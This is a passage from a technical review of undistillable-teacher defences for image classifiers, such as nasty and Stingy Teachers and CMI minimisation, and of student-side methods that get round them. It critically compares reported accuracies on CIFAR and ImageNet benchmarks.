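Ma and colleagues measured the defense's effect on the teacher only by accuracy, not by the total change in its output probabilities, so these figures don't show the effect on customers who use more than the top answer. Two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so some of the nasty teacher's top answers may also differ from a normal teacher's.

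### What it does to students

In the main experiments, the students trained on the teacher's full training set with all its true labels. Their loss gave the soft targets a weight of 0.9 and the labels a weight of 0.1, and it used the same temperature as the nasty teacher's training. All values in the table are accuracies in percent.

| Student | Labels only | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-50 | Nasty ResNeXt-29 |
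|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Plain CNN, 5 layers | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 | – | – |
| ResNetC-20 | 92.28 | 92.49 | 88.01 | – | – |
| ResNetC-32 | 93.04 | 93.31 | 89.69 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 | – | – |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 | 63.16 | 58.99 |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 | 3.36 | 1.55 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 | 71.94 | 68.52 |
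| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | | |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 55.74 | 58.09 | 23.16 | 41.84 | 42.73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 51.72 | 55.99 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 61.45 | 44.73 | 48.24 | 54.53 |

Every student trained by a nasty teacher was less accurate than the same model trained on labels alone. The smallest drop was 1.72 percentage points, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Sharing the teacher's architecture didn't help. A ResNeXt-29 taught by a nasty ResNeXt-29 reached 75.08% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.85% from labels alone. The MobileNetV2 students had every correct label but still learned almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing would give 1% and 0.5%.

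A student harmed by a nasty teacher can pass the harm on to its own student. In *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) distilled a nasty ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18, then used that student to teach another ResNet-18. The first student reached 72.47% on CIFAR-100 and the second reached 70.99%, both below the labels-only baseline of 77.55%. An attacker therefore can't remove the distortion by distilling twice. The second student's result also shows that the first had learned a harmful pattern of probabilities and had not simply trained badly.

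### Why does the damage vary so much?

Ma and colleagues suggest that light networks lose more accuracy because they rely more on the teacher's guidance. The results on CIFAR-100 fit this only partly. ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are both light networks, their baseline accuracies are two points apart, and they gain similar amounts from an ordinary teacher. Yet a nasty ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of one by 6.68 points and the other by 65.67. On CIFAR-10, the plain CNN was by far the weakest student but lost slightly less than ResNetC-20.

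A fragile design alone doesn't explain MobileNetV2's collapse. When Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two random seeds, distilling from a nasty ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy only from 90.12% to 88.13% on CIFAR-10, but from 69.24% to 7.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.01% to 4.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. The collapse is therefore reproducible, but it depends on some difference between the CIFAR-10 experiment and the other two. That difference could be the number of classes, which is larger in the other two datasets, or the temperature, which both groups set to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the others. Their results can't separate the two explanations.

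The temperature could plausibly explain the student accuracies of 1 to 3%, which look more like failed training than like a student that has learned false similarities, such as between cats and trucks. With the usual factor $T^2$, the soft targets contribute a gradient on each student logit proportional to $T(q_i - p_i)$, where $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the two networks' softened probabilities. At temperature 20 and a weight of 0.9, a given gap in probability produces a gradient 180 times as large from the soft targets as from the label; at temperature 4, it is 36 times as large. This does no harm with an ordinary teacher, because both networks' probabilities are nearly flat at temperature 20 and the gaps are tiny. If a nasty teacher's false similarities are strong enough to remain after softening, the gaps stay large and the steps could become too big for training to settle. Ma and colleagues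 mention that some students diverged during training.

The results were much milder in a more recent test. In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) trained their own nasty teachers and distilled them at temperature 4 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their baseline was a student trained with label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a target that gives every class some probability. Across six teacher-student pairs, the distilled students scored from 0.07 points above that baseline to 1.04 points below it.

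All three groups tested a ResNet-18 student with a nasty ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-100:

| | Temperature | Baseline (%) | Student of nasty teacher (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20 | 77.44 | 71.94 | 5.50 |
| Kundu and colleagues | 20 | 77.55 | 72.28 | 5.27 |
| Ye and colleagues | 4 | 78.76 | 78.41 | 0.35 |

Ye and colleagues used an $\omega$ of 0.01 for this teacher, twice the original value, so a weaker defence doesn't obviously explain the difference. But they write the nasty teacher's loss without a temperature, so their teachers may differ from the originals in other ways. On Tiny-ImageNet they used an $\omega$ of 0.001, a tenth of the original, because they wanted the teacher to lose less than half a point. The small damage there may reflect a weaker defence.

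Even with the same teacher and student, the result can depend heavily on the attacker's distillation method. In the same tests, ShuffleNetV2 reached 72.44% accuracy with ordinary distillation from a nasty VGG16, close to its baseline of 72.65%. It reached only 6.24% with a variant that splits the loss into separately weighted parts for the right class and the wrong classes. The other three pairs on CIFAR-100 didn't collapse under that variant. The near-total failures seem to depend on the particular combination of teacher, student and method, and an attacker who saw one would presumably change a setting and try again.

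### Changing the settings

Ma and colleagues varied the attacker's settings one at a time, with ResNet-18 teachers. The nasty teacher lowered the student's accuracy at every temperature they tried, from 1 to 20, and generally by more at higher temperatures. The harm at temperature 1 matters in practice because an attacker who trains on the probabilities as received is also affected.

Ma and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight on the soft targets, from 0.1 to 1. Students did better when $\alpha$ was small, but they point out that such a student also learns less from the teacher. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to stop distillation, but it also means that an attacker can limit the harm to the student just by lowering $\alpha$.

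A repeat of the test used 10% to 90% of the training data, because an attacker may have only part of it. The nasty teacher's students did consistently worse than those of an ordinary teacher. The defence therefore reduces what the attacker gains, though this comparison doesn't show that an attacker with a tenth of the pictures would be better off without the teacher.

Students larger than the nasty teacher also performed worse after distillation. An ordinary ResNet-18 teacher slightly improved a stronger student in three of four tests, but the nasty version made the student worse in all four.

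| Larger student (%) | Labels only | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.98 | 94.45 | 93.13 |
| ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-10 | 95.60 | 95.92 | 92.20 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.12 | 79.94 | 74.28 |
| ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-100 | 81.85 | 82.14 | 78.88 |

A larger $\omega$ harmed students more but also lowered the teacher's accuracy more. Ma and colleagues tried values up to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The teacher's owner can choose $\omega$ to balance these effects, but can't know in advance how a given value will affect an unknown student.

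The frozen network's architecture had a less obvious effect. The next table shows how many points a nasty ResNet-18 and its students lost on CIFAR-10 when the frozen network was a ResNet-18, a ResNeXt-29 or a plain CNN.

| Frozen network | Teacher's loss | Plain CNN student | ResNetC-20 student | ResNetC-32 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 4.18 | 4.27 | 3.35 | 1.72 |
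| ResNeXt-29 | 0.58 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Plain CNN | 1.31 | 9.52 | 3.96 | 2.64 | 1.08 |

Ma and colleagues read this as a sign that weak frozen networks may produce less effective nasty teachers. That is true for three of the students, and the teacher also lost more. But the plain CNN student lost more than twice as much with the weak frozen network as with either of the others. The ResNet-18 student likewise lost most when the frozen network was a ResNet-18. The frozen network may therefore act somewhat like a proxy student, with the most damage done to students of the same design. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences for ResNet-18 are well under a point.

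### Students without any pictures

Ma and colleagues also tested nasty teachers against attackers who have no training images. They used a method called DAFL, in which the attacker trains a network to generate images that the teacher responds to strongly, then trains the student on the teacher's answers to those images. The teacher was a ResNet-34 and the student a ResNet-18. Replacing an ordinary teacher with a nasty one lowered the student's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.06% to 65.67% on CIFAR-100. The nasty teachers were a little under one point less accurate than the ordinary ones. For this test, they set $\omega$ to 0.04, ten times the value in their main CIFAR-10 experiment.

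They consider a drop of more than five points unacceptable for uses such as autonomous driving, but for most attackers the result would still be good. An attacker with no pictures and no labels could not train a classifier on his own, and from the protected model alone he gets one that is right 86% of the time on ten classes. By the two tests of Jandial and colleagues, both the defence and the theft succeeded.

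Another technique, DeepInversion, starts from random noise and adjusts it until the teacher classifies it as a given class. Images recovered this way from the ordinary ResNet-34 looked lifelike, while those from the nasty one contained distorted noise and features of the wrong class. This side effect could help an owner keep training data private. However, both DAFL and DeepInversion normally compute derivatives through the teacher, which requires its weights. They therefore better represent an attacker who has a copy of the network than one who can only query a service.

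### The false-peaks hypothesis

Ma and colleagues plotted the softened outputs for individual CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary ResNet-18 consistently gave one peak, at the right class, while the nasty ResNet-18 gave several. For example, bird and dog might both score highly for the same picture, although the two classes don't especially resemble each other. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that the extra peaks give the student false information about how classes relate and so mislead its training. The derivative of the nasty loss makes such peaks likely, because it keeps raising the scores of classes that already score higher than they do in the ordinary network.

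The hypothesis doesn't fully explain the damage, because the nasty teacher's top answer is still usually right, and a student that copied its probabilities exactly would be about as accurate as the teacher. False peaks can lower a student's accuracy only if it copies imperfectly. With 0.43 for cat and 0.38 for truck, a small error can put truck first, and a peak unrelated to the picture's content is probably hard to predict for new pictures. Light networks copy less exactly, which would fit their larger accuracy losses on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, for instance by adding false peaks to an ordinary teacher's output and changing nothing else.

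A year later, some of the same researchers wrote in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) that it was unclear why the distorted probabilities are so harmful when the correct label still ranks first. They proposed that the harm comes from concentrating nearly all the probability on a few classes, whether or not those classes are wrong.

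## Is it enough to hide most of the probabilities?

If sparse probabilities are enough to harm a student, the owner doesn't need to retrain the model. Ma and colleagues built a defence called the Stingy Teacher on this idea. They take an ordinary network, keep the logits of its few highest classes and set the others to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those other classes a probability of zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The top class doesn't change, so the teacher loses no accuracy. The similarities between classes that a Stingy Teacher still shows are true, unlike the extra peaks in a nasty teacher's output.

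With two classes kept, the photograph of the cat gets these values:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, full | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1, stingy | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 4, full | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 4, stingy | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 20, full | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Temperature 20, stingy | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

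At temperature 1, the total change is less than 0.01, so a customer would hardly notice it on a confident answer like this one. The change becomes large only when the attacker raises the temperature, which is a standard step in distillation.

### Why would missing classes hurt a student?

Ma and colleagues argue that the student can't tell the kept classes apart. At a high temperature, each of the *N* kept classes has a probability close to 1/*N*, and the KL term of the student's loss becomes roughly

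$$-\log N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\in M}\log q_k$$

where $M$ is the set of kept classes and $q_k$ is the student's softened probability for class *k*. This is lowest when the student gives all the kept classes the same probability, whereas a hard label would raise only one of them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the student will "undoubtedly" predict wrongly.

That claim is too strong, because the table shows the same ratio of cat to dog with and without the missing classes at every temperature. The harm must therefore come from imperfect copying, as it does with a nasty teacher's false peaks. At temperature 20, cat is only 0.05 above dog, while both are about half a unit above truck and ship. The student therefore gets a much stronger push to separate the kept classes from the dropped ones than to pick the right class among those kept. That push never quite ends, because a probability of zero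 requires a logit of minus infinity. An ordinary teacher also puts cat and dog close together at temperature 20, but its list has no large gaps to outweigh the small one.

### Sparse outputs compared with false ones

Ma and colleagues report that the Stingy Teacher harms students more than the nasty teacher does, both in ordinary distillation and when the attacker has no pictures. Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, repeated the comparison for ordinary distillation and added their own defence. They objected that the Stingy Teacher only edits the outputs of an intact network, and they wanted to distort the weights instead.

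Yilmaz and Keles first make an adversarial version of every training picture, altering it step by step to raise an ordinary network's error. The ordinary network usually gives these altered pictures a confident wrong answer. For CIFAR-100, they keep only the top 7% of its scores on each altered picture. They then train a new teacher to classify the original picture correctly while moving its output at temperature 30 towards those remaining scores. The new teacher therefore gives a picture of a cat the right top class, plus a few peaks from the ordinary network's wrong answer on the altered version.

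The next table shows student accuracies on CIFAR-100 in percent. The attacker trained at temperature 20, as in the original nasty-teacher experiments, and the Stingy Teacher kept 20 of the 100 classes. The trained sparse teacher is a control. It was trained like the adversarial sparse teacher, but to match an ordinary network's sparse scores on the unaltered pictures.

| Student trained with | ShuffleNetV2, ResNet-18 teacher | ResNet-18, ResNet-18 teacher | ShuffleNetV2, ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 teacher |
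|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.10 | 78.28 | 72.10 | 78.28 |
| Ordinary teacher | 74.38 | 79.12 | 74.00 | 79.27 |
| Nasty teacher | 65.01 | 74.68 | 67.14 | 73.87 |
| Stingy Teacher | 50.49 | 55.30 | 46.46 | 54.22 |
| Trained sparse teacher | 68.47 | 77.42 | 70.28 | 76.16 |
| Adversarial sparse teacher | 43.25 | 65.90 | 43.18 | 65.05 |

The Stingy Teacher did far more harm than the nasty teacher in all four pairings. The adversarial version hurt ShuffleNetV2 even more, but it hurt ResNet-18 about ten points less. It also lowered the ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy by 1.67 points but raised the ResNet-50 teacher's by 0.30.

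Results on CIFAR-10, at temperature 4, were less consistent. A ResNetC-20 student reached 67.98% accuracy with the Stingy Teacher, compared with 88.54% with the nasty teacher and 92.37% when trained on labels alone. A plain CNN reached about 83% with either defence. The ResNetC-20 student's large drop is hard to explain. Yilmaz and Keles kept the probabilities for only a tenth of the classes, which on CIFAR-10 is one class, so the student should have received the teacher's hard labels. Training on hard labels from a teacher with 95% accuracy shouldn't by itself lower the student's accuracy by 24 points.

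In the control, sparsity learned in training lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-18 teacher by less than one point. False content without sparsity did no damage. When Yilmaz and Keles kept all the scores from the adversarial pictures, the same student reached 79.69%, above its labels-only baseline. It lost 12 points only when the scores were both sparse and false. However, a full list of 100 probabilities is almost flat at temperature 30, so the unsparsified version may have contained too little false information to mislead the student.

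Yilmaz and Keles also measured the entropy of the softened outputs for two CIFAR-100 classes. Entropy is low when a few classes hold nearly all the probability, and on their scale a flat list of 100 classes scores 2. The average was about 2.00 for the ordinary teacher, 0.25 and 0.71 for the nasty teacher, 0.24 and 0.67 for the trained sparse teacher, and 1.77 and 1.56 for the adversarial sparse teacher. The adversarial sparse teacher was the most damaging of the three defences even though its outputs were the least concentrated, which concentration alone would not predict. The results fit the idea of indistinguishable classes better, because a list with several peaks close to the correct one is harder to learn from than a list dominated by the correct class, despite being less concentrated.

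The adversarial teacher's outputs are probably this flat because Yilmaz and Keles replaced the KL divergence with the loss $\sum_i e^{p_i}(p_i-q_i)$, where $p$ is the teacher's output and $q$ is the sparse target. For a target of 0.9 and 0.1, this loss is zero when the output matches exactly but −0.13 when the output is 0.7 and 0.3, so training settles on an output flatter than the target. With the KL divergence, the student fell further, to 60.1%, but the teacher fell to 66.5%, which is too poor to sell.

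### A lower temperature removes most of the harm

Ye and colleagues tested the Stingy Teacher with one tenth of the classes kept. The attacker used temperature 4 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and temperature 1 on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs. Across eight teacher-student pairs, students trained by ordinary distillation scored between 0.15 points below and 0.62 points above a student trained with label smoothing and no teacher.

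Yilmaz and Keles also tested one of these pairs, a ResNet-50 teaching a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their student lost 24 points at temperature 20, while Ye and colleagues' student gained 0.2 at temperature 4, even though Ye and colleagues kept only half as many classes. The two groups' training also differed in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole difference. Still, an attacker has to try several temperatures anyway, and on this evidence one of the ordinary choices would get past the defence.

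### A few scores can be enough

Developers who distil their own language models have a practical reason to want short lists. Storing a probability for every possible token at every position takes a great deal of space, so they often store only the top few. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, prove that this gives the student a biased picture of the teacher. If $t_i$ is the teacher's true probability and $K$ the set of kept tokens, the student's target becomes

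$$\tilde t_i=\frac{t_i}{\sum_{k\in K}t_k}\quad\text{for } i\in K,\qquad \tilde t_i=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

In the cat example at temperature 4, cat and dog together have a true probability of 0.78. Dividing by 0.78 raises cat from 0.49 to 0.62 and dog from 0.30 to 0.38, so both are 28% too high, while truck and ship are always zero. More training doesn't correct this, because the list contains the same error each time. At temperature 1, cat and dog together have a probability of 0.996, so the bias almost disappears. The bias can be larger for a language model, where tens of thousands of unlikely tokens may together hold a noticeable share of the probability.

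Anshumann and colleagues remove the bias with importance sampling, which chooses tokens at random instead of always taking the top ones. The owner draws token *i* with a known probability $r_i$ and gives the draw a weight of $t_i/r_i$. On average, token *i* receives $r_i \times t_i/r_i = t_i$, its true probability. If the owner draws from the teacher's distribution, every draw has the same weight.

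With two draws at temperature 4, the list for the cat photograph might be half cat and half truck, which is worse than the truncated list. Over ten draws, the expected counts are about five for cat, three for dog, and one each for truck and ship. Individual lists can be very wrong, but each of the student's training steps depends on the target only through the difference $q_i-p_i$, so the average of many noisy steps equals the step from the full list.

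Students trained on sampled lists of about 12 tokens per position, or 0.01% of the logits, performed competitively with students that saw every probability.

This result weakens the case for sparsity as a defence. A student can learn almost as well from a list with 99.99% of its entries missing as from the full one, so the damage from a truncated list comes from omitting the same classes every time and from how the student treats the zeros. A defender who always returns only the top few probabilities keeps the bias in place, because an attacker can't sample the missing entries. But when a language model picks each word at random, in proportion to its probabilities, each word is an unbiased sample from the full distribution.

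### Conditional mutual information

A Stingy Teacher also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the classes it keeps, and these ratios vary from picture to picture. Ye and colleagues try to remove this variation, which they measure with conditional mutual information (CMI).

For one class *y*, let $p_X$ be the teacher's distribution for a picture $X$ of that class and $s_y$ the average of these distributions over all such pictures. Then

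$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y=y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_X\,\|\,s_y)\mid Y=y\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the true label and $\hat Y$ is a label drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. The quantity measures how much the output reveals about the picture to someone who already knows its correct label. For cats, it is zero if every cat picture gets the same list of probabilities. The CMI of the whole classifier is the average over all classes.

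Suppose a class has two pictures, the usual cat with logits of 6, 4, 0 and 0, and another with the logits for dog and truck swapped. At temperature 4, the average distribution gives dog and truck 0.20 each. The CMI is 0.073 at temperature 1, 0.093 at temperature 2, 0.045 at temperature 4 and 0.002 at temperature 20. Ye and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with the peak between temperatures of about 1.3 and 4 for the three classes they plotted. An attacker can therefore look for the temperature at which the teacher's outputs reveal the most, and can use a different one for each class.

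The owner therefore has to reduce the worst case. Ye and colleagues train the teacher to minimise

$$\mathrm{XE}+\lambda\sum_y P(y)\,\max_{T_y} I_{T_y}(y)$$

where XE is the usual cross-entropy on the true labels, $P(y)$ is the frequency of class *y*, $I_{T_y}(y)$ is its CMI at temperature $T_y$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Because the maximum is awkward to optimise directly, they sample *N* temperatures and use

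$$\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big(\omega\, I_{T_i}(y)\big)\right]$$

When $\omega$ is large, the largest CMI dominates the sum, so the expression is close to the maximum. Setting $\omega$ to 20 or 30 protected the teacher best, and above 30 the exponentials could become too large to compute. Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the average distribution for each class from a batch of pictures. The second holds those averages fixed and updates the network's weights to bring the individual outputs closer to them.

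If this works perfectly, the teacher adds only one fixed list of probabilities per class to what the true labels provide. Label smoothing gives a student much the same information without a teacher. Ye and colleagues therefore call a teacher undistillable if no distillation method produces a student that beats one trained with label smoothing.

Some independent evidence supports the link between variation and learning. According to AlphaGalileo's *Key findings illustrating dark knowledge to facilitate powerful distillation* (2026), a team led by De-Chuan Zhan found that the variance of a teacher's wrong-class probabilities rises and then falls as the teacher grows, and that distillation gets worse when this variance shrinks. The variance is related to CMI but not identical to it. A later defence for language models, which passes the logits through a matrix, also minimises CMI.

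### Does it stop distillation?

Ye and colleagues tried seven methods of training students from their teachers. Ordinary distillation and two refinements of it were designed for an unprotected teacher. The other four were methods an attacker could use against a protected one. The table gives the best student's accuracy, in percent, across all seven methods.

| Teacher and student | Label smoothing, no teacher | Best student, Stingy Teacher | Best student, CMI-minimised teacher |
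|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| VGG16, VGG11 | 71.94 | 72.09 | 71.87 |
| VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.67 | 72.53 |
| ResNet-50, VGG11 | 71.94 | 72.13 | 71.86 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 79.02 | 78.64 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 64.12 | 63.28 |
| ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 61.36 | 60.58 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 70.89 | 71.02 | 70.69 |
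| ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | 70.93 | 71.25 | 70.86 |

In Ye and colleagues' tests, no student of a CMI-minimised teacher beat the baseline, while every other defence failed against at least one distillation method. But the students fell short by only 0.03 to 0.28 points. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds for the ResNet-50 and VGG11 pair, and the distilled student scored below the baseline every time, by 0.09 to 0.27 points.

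The choice of baseline makes the result less convincing. Ye and colleagues tried 13 strengths of label smoothing and say they selected one whose accuracy exceeded that of all the distilled students. That can't be literally true, since students of the other defences did beat it, but choosing a baseline by comparing it with the students' results favours the conclusion that the teacher is undistillable. The margins are so small that a slightly weaker baseline could reverse that conclusion. They also acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and testing seven methods can't show that a teacher meets a definition covering every possible method.

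Unlike nasty teachers, the networks protected by this method became more accurate. Across ten architectures on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.32 points over ordinary training. But the confidence score may be less useful to customers for finding doubtful pictures if a clear picture of a cat and a doubtful one get almost the same list of probabilities.

An attacker without true labels can still gain much from a teacher that gives nearly the same probabilities for every cat, because its answers still label the attacker's pictures. With one of the seven methods, which trains only on the teacher's answers, students of the CMI-minimised teachers reached between 60.58 and 66.89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Reverse sigmoid held the same students to between 26.09 and 55.86% and was the better defence in all four pairs.

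## Can a student learn from a nasty teacher after all?

An attacker who has true labels gains from a nasty teacher only if the student does better than one trained on the labels alone. In 2021 and 2022, two groups attacked the defence of Ma and colleagues. They reported improvements of up to 59 and 69 points over students that a nasty teacher had ruined. The gains over students trained on labels alone are far smaller, and some of them may not come from the teacher.

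### Keeping the teacher out of the last layers

Ordinary distillation compares the teacher's probabilities with the output of the student's last layer, so the teacher's signal affects every layer of the student. Kundu and colleagues instead use a "skeptical student", which has a small extra classifier partway through and receives the teacher's signal there. That signal changes only the layers before the extra classifier, while the later layers learn from the true labels.

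They first tried the idea on CIFAR-100, with a nasty ResNet-50 as the teacher and a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, as the student. The student reached 72.47% accuracy when the teacher's signal entered at the end and 77.19% when it entered after the first block. A student trained on labels alone reached 77.55%. But moving the signal to an early block also weakened an ordinary teacher's influence, which lowered the student's accuracy by up to 1.56 points.

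To make up for this, Kundu and colleagues added self-distillation, in which a network's own final output serves as a teacher for its earlier layers. In the finished version, the teacher's signal enters after the second block, and another extra classifier, after the third block, learns from the student's final classifier. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

$$L = \big[\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{XE}(a',y)\big]+\big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{XE}(b',y)\big]+\mathrm{XE}(q',y)$$

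where $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $a$ and $b$ are those of the extra classifiers after the second and third blocks, and $q$ is that of the final classifier. A prime marks temperature 1. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.9 and 0.7. The attacker can remove both extra classifiers after training, so the student costs no more to run.

The next table gives student accuracies in percent. The last column shows what ordinary distillation from an ordinary teacher would have achieved.

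| Teacher and student | Labels only | Nasty teacher, ordinary student | Nasty teacher, skeptical student | Ordinary teacher, ordinary student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 77.55 | 75.00 | 77.33 | 78.96 |
| ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 69.24 | 7.13 | 66.62 | 75.12 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 77.55 | 72.28 | 77.25 | 79.21 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | 78.04 | 74.14 | 78.65 | 79.56 |
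| ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 69.24 | 7.72 | 66.38 | 75.28 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 63.07 | 53.60 | 65.76 | 67.35 |
| ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 57.01 | 4.81 | 54.74 | 64.99 |

The skeptical student avoids most of the harm. With the ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2's accuracy rises from 7.13% to 66.62%. That is still below the 69.24% it reaches by training on labels alone and the 75.12% it reaches with an ordinary teacher. Across all 12 pairs, including five on CIFAR-10, the skeptical student beat the labels-only baseline in six and fell short in the other six.

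Even the six successes don't show that the student learned anything from the nasty teacher, because Kundu and colleagues didn't test a student with the extra classifiers and self-distillation but no teacher. These additions could improve accuracy by themselves. The self-distillation term as printed also lacks the factor $T^2$. If the code follows the formula, the soft targets in that term contribute very little at temperature 20, and the extra classifier after the third block learns mostly from the labels.

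An attacker who doesn't know whether a teacher is nasty can still use this design. Kundu and colleagues also combined the outputs of the student's classifiers. With an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100, this raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 71.63% to 75.45%, slightly more than ordinary distillation achieved. With the nasty version of that teacher, it lowered accuracy from 66.62% to 64.26%, because the classifier that had learned from the teacher was less accurate. The attacker could find out which output to use by testing them on a few held-out labelled pictures.

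The skeptical student also doesn't pass the harm on to its own students, as an ordinary student of a nasty teacher does. On CIFAR-100, a skeptical ResNet-18 with 77.43% accuracy taught another ResNet-18 to 79.22%, which is 1.67 points above the labels-only baseline. With an ordinary first student, the second student reached only 70.99%. But a ResNet-18 that had learned from labels alone taught another to 78.96% in the same experiments, so the nasty teacher may not have contributed to the second student's gain.

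### Flattening the false peaks

Jandial and colleagues left the student's design alone and changed the teacher's answers before training on them. Like Ma and colleagues, they blame the false peaks for the harm. Their first method, high-temperature composition, softens the answer at a temperature of about 50 or more and then mixes in the true label:

$$t=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,p$$

Here $y$ gives all the probability to the right class, $p$ is the softened answer, and $t$ is the student's new target. The nasty teacher from the earlier example gave the photograph of the cat logits of 6 for cat, 5.5 for truck, and 0 for dog and ship. At temperature 50 and $\alpha = 0.9$, those become:

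| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher, temperature 4 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Nasty teacher, temperature 50 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mixed with the true label | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Label smoothing, same weight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The high temperature shrinks the error but doesn't remove the false similarity, since truck still ranks above dog. Mixing in the true label then puts cat clearly first. Cat leads truck by less than 0.003 before mixing and by 0.10 afterwards, almost all of which comes from the label.

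The last row shows the target that label smoothing would give without any teacher. The total difference between the last two rows is about 0.05. At an infinite temperature the two rows would be identical, and Ye and colleagues cite a proof that distillation in general becomes label smoothing in that limit. Label smoothing can improve a student's accuracy, so a student trained on the mixed target could beat the labels-only baseline without learning anything from the teacher.

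The degree of resemblance depends on the settings. Jandial and colleagues multiply the teacher's part of the loss by another factor, $m$, chosen from 1, 5, 10 and 50. The example uses $m = 1$. With $m = 50$, the label's share of the target would drop from 10% to about 0.2%, and the target would be close to the second row of the table.

### Averaging networks that disagree

The second method tries to recover the similarities that the nasty teacher hides. The attacker trains a new network with the same loss used to train the nasty teacher, but the frozen network it must differ from is now the nasty teacher itself. The new network should then classify correctly but put its false peaks in different places. The attacker can train a third network to differ from the second, and so on. Jandial and colleagues used at most four networks, including the nasty teacher, and trained the student on their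 average output. They call this a sequence of contrastive models.

Suppose the second network gives the cat photograph logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog, 0 for truck and 5 for ship. Averaging these with the nasty teacher's logits gives 6, 1.5, 2.75 and 2.5. At temperature 4, truck's probability falls from 0.38 to 0.20. Averaging shrinks the false peaks at truck and ship because each appears in only one network. If cats look like dogs, the score for dog should recur across the sequence and survive the averaging, although the loss doesn't guarantee this.

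Jandial and colleagues measured how far the nasty teacher's output and the average each were from the output of the ordinary teacher, which the nasty one had learned to avoid matching. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging cut the KL divergence from 14.6 to 5.8, though averaging with any sound network might also bring the output much closer to the ordinary teacher's.

Both methods improved students greatly. The next table gives accuracies in percent with ResNet-18 teachers.

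| Student | Labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher, ordinary distillation | High-temperature composition | Sequence of contrastive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Plain CNN | 86.31 | 87.83 | 82.27 | 87.38 | 87.85 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.58 | 89.30 | 31.73 | 90.03 | 90.48 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 91.03 | 91.17 | 79.73 | 91.61 | 91.93 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Plain CNN | 58.38 | 62.35 | 58.62 | 61.21 | 61.31 |
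| MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | 71.01 | 71.06 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | 74.04 | 75.23 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | | |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.69 | 61.00 | 0.85 | 56.28 | 61.01 |
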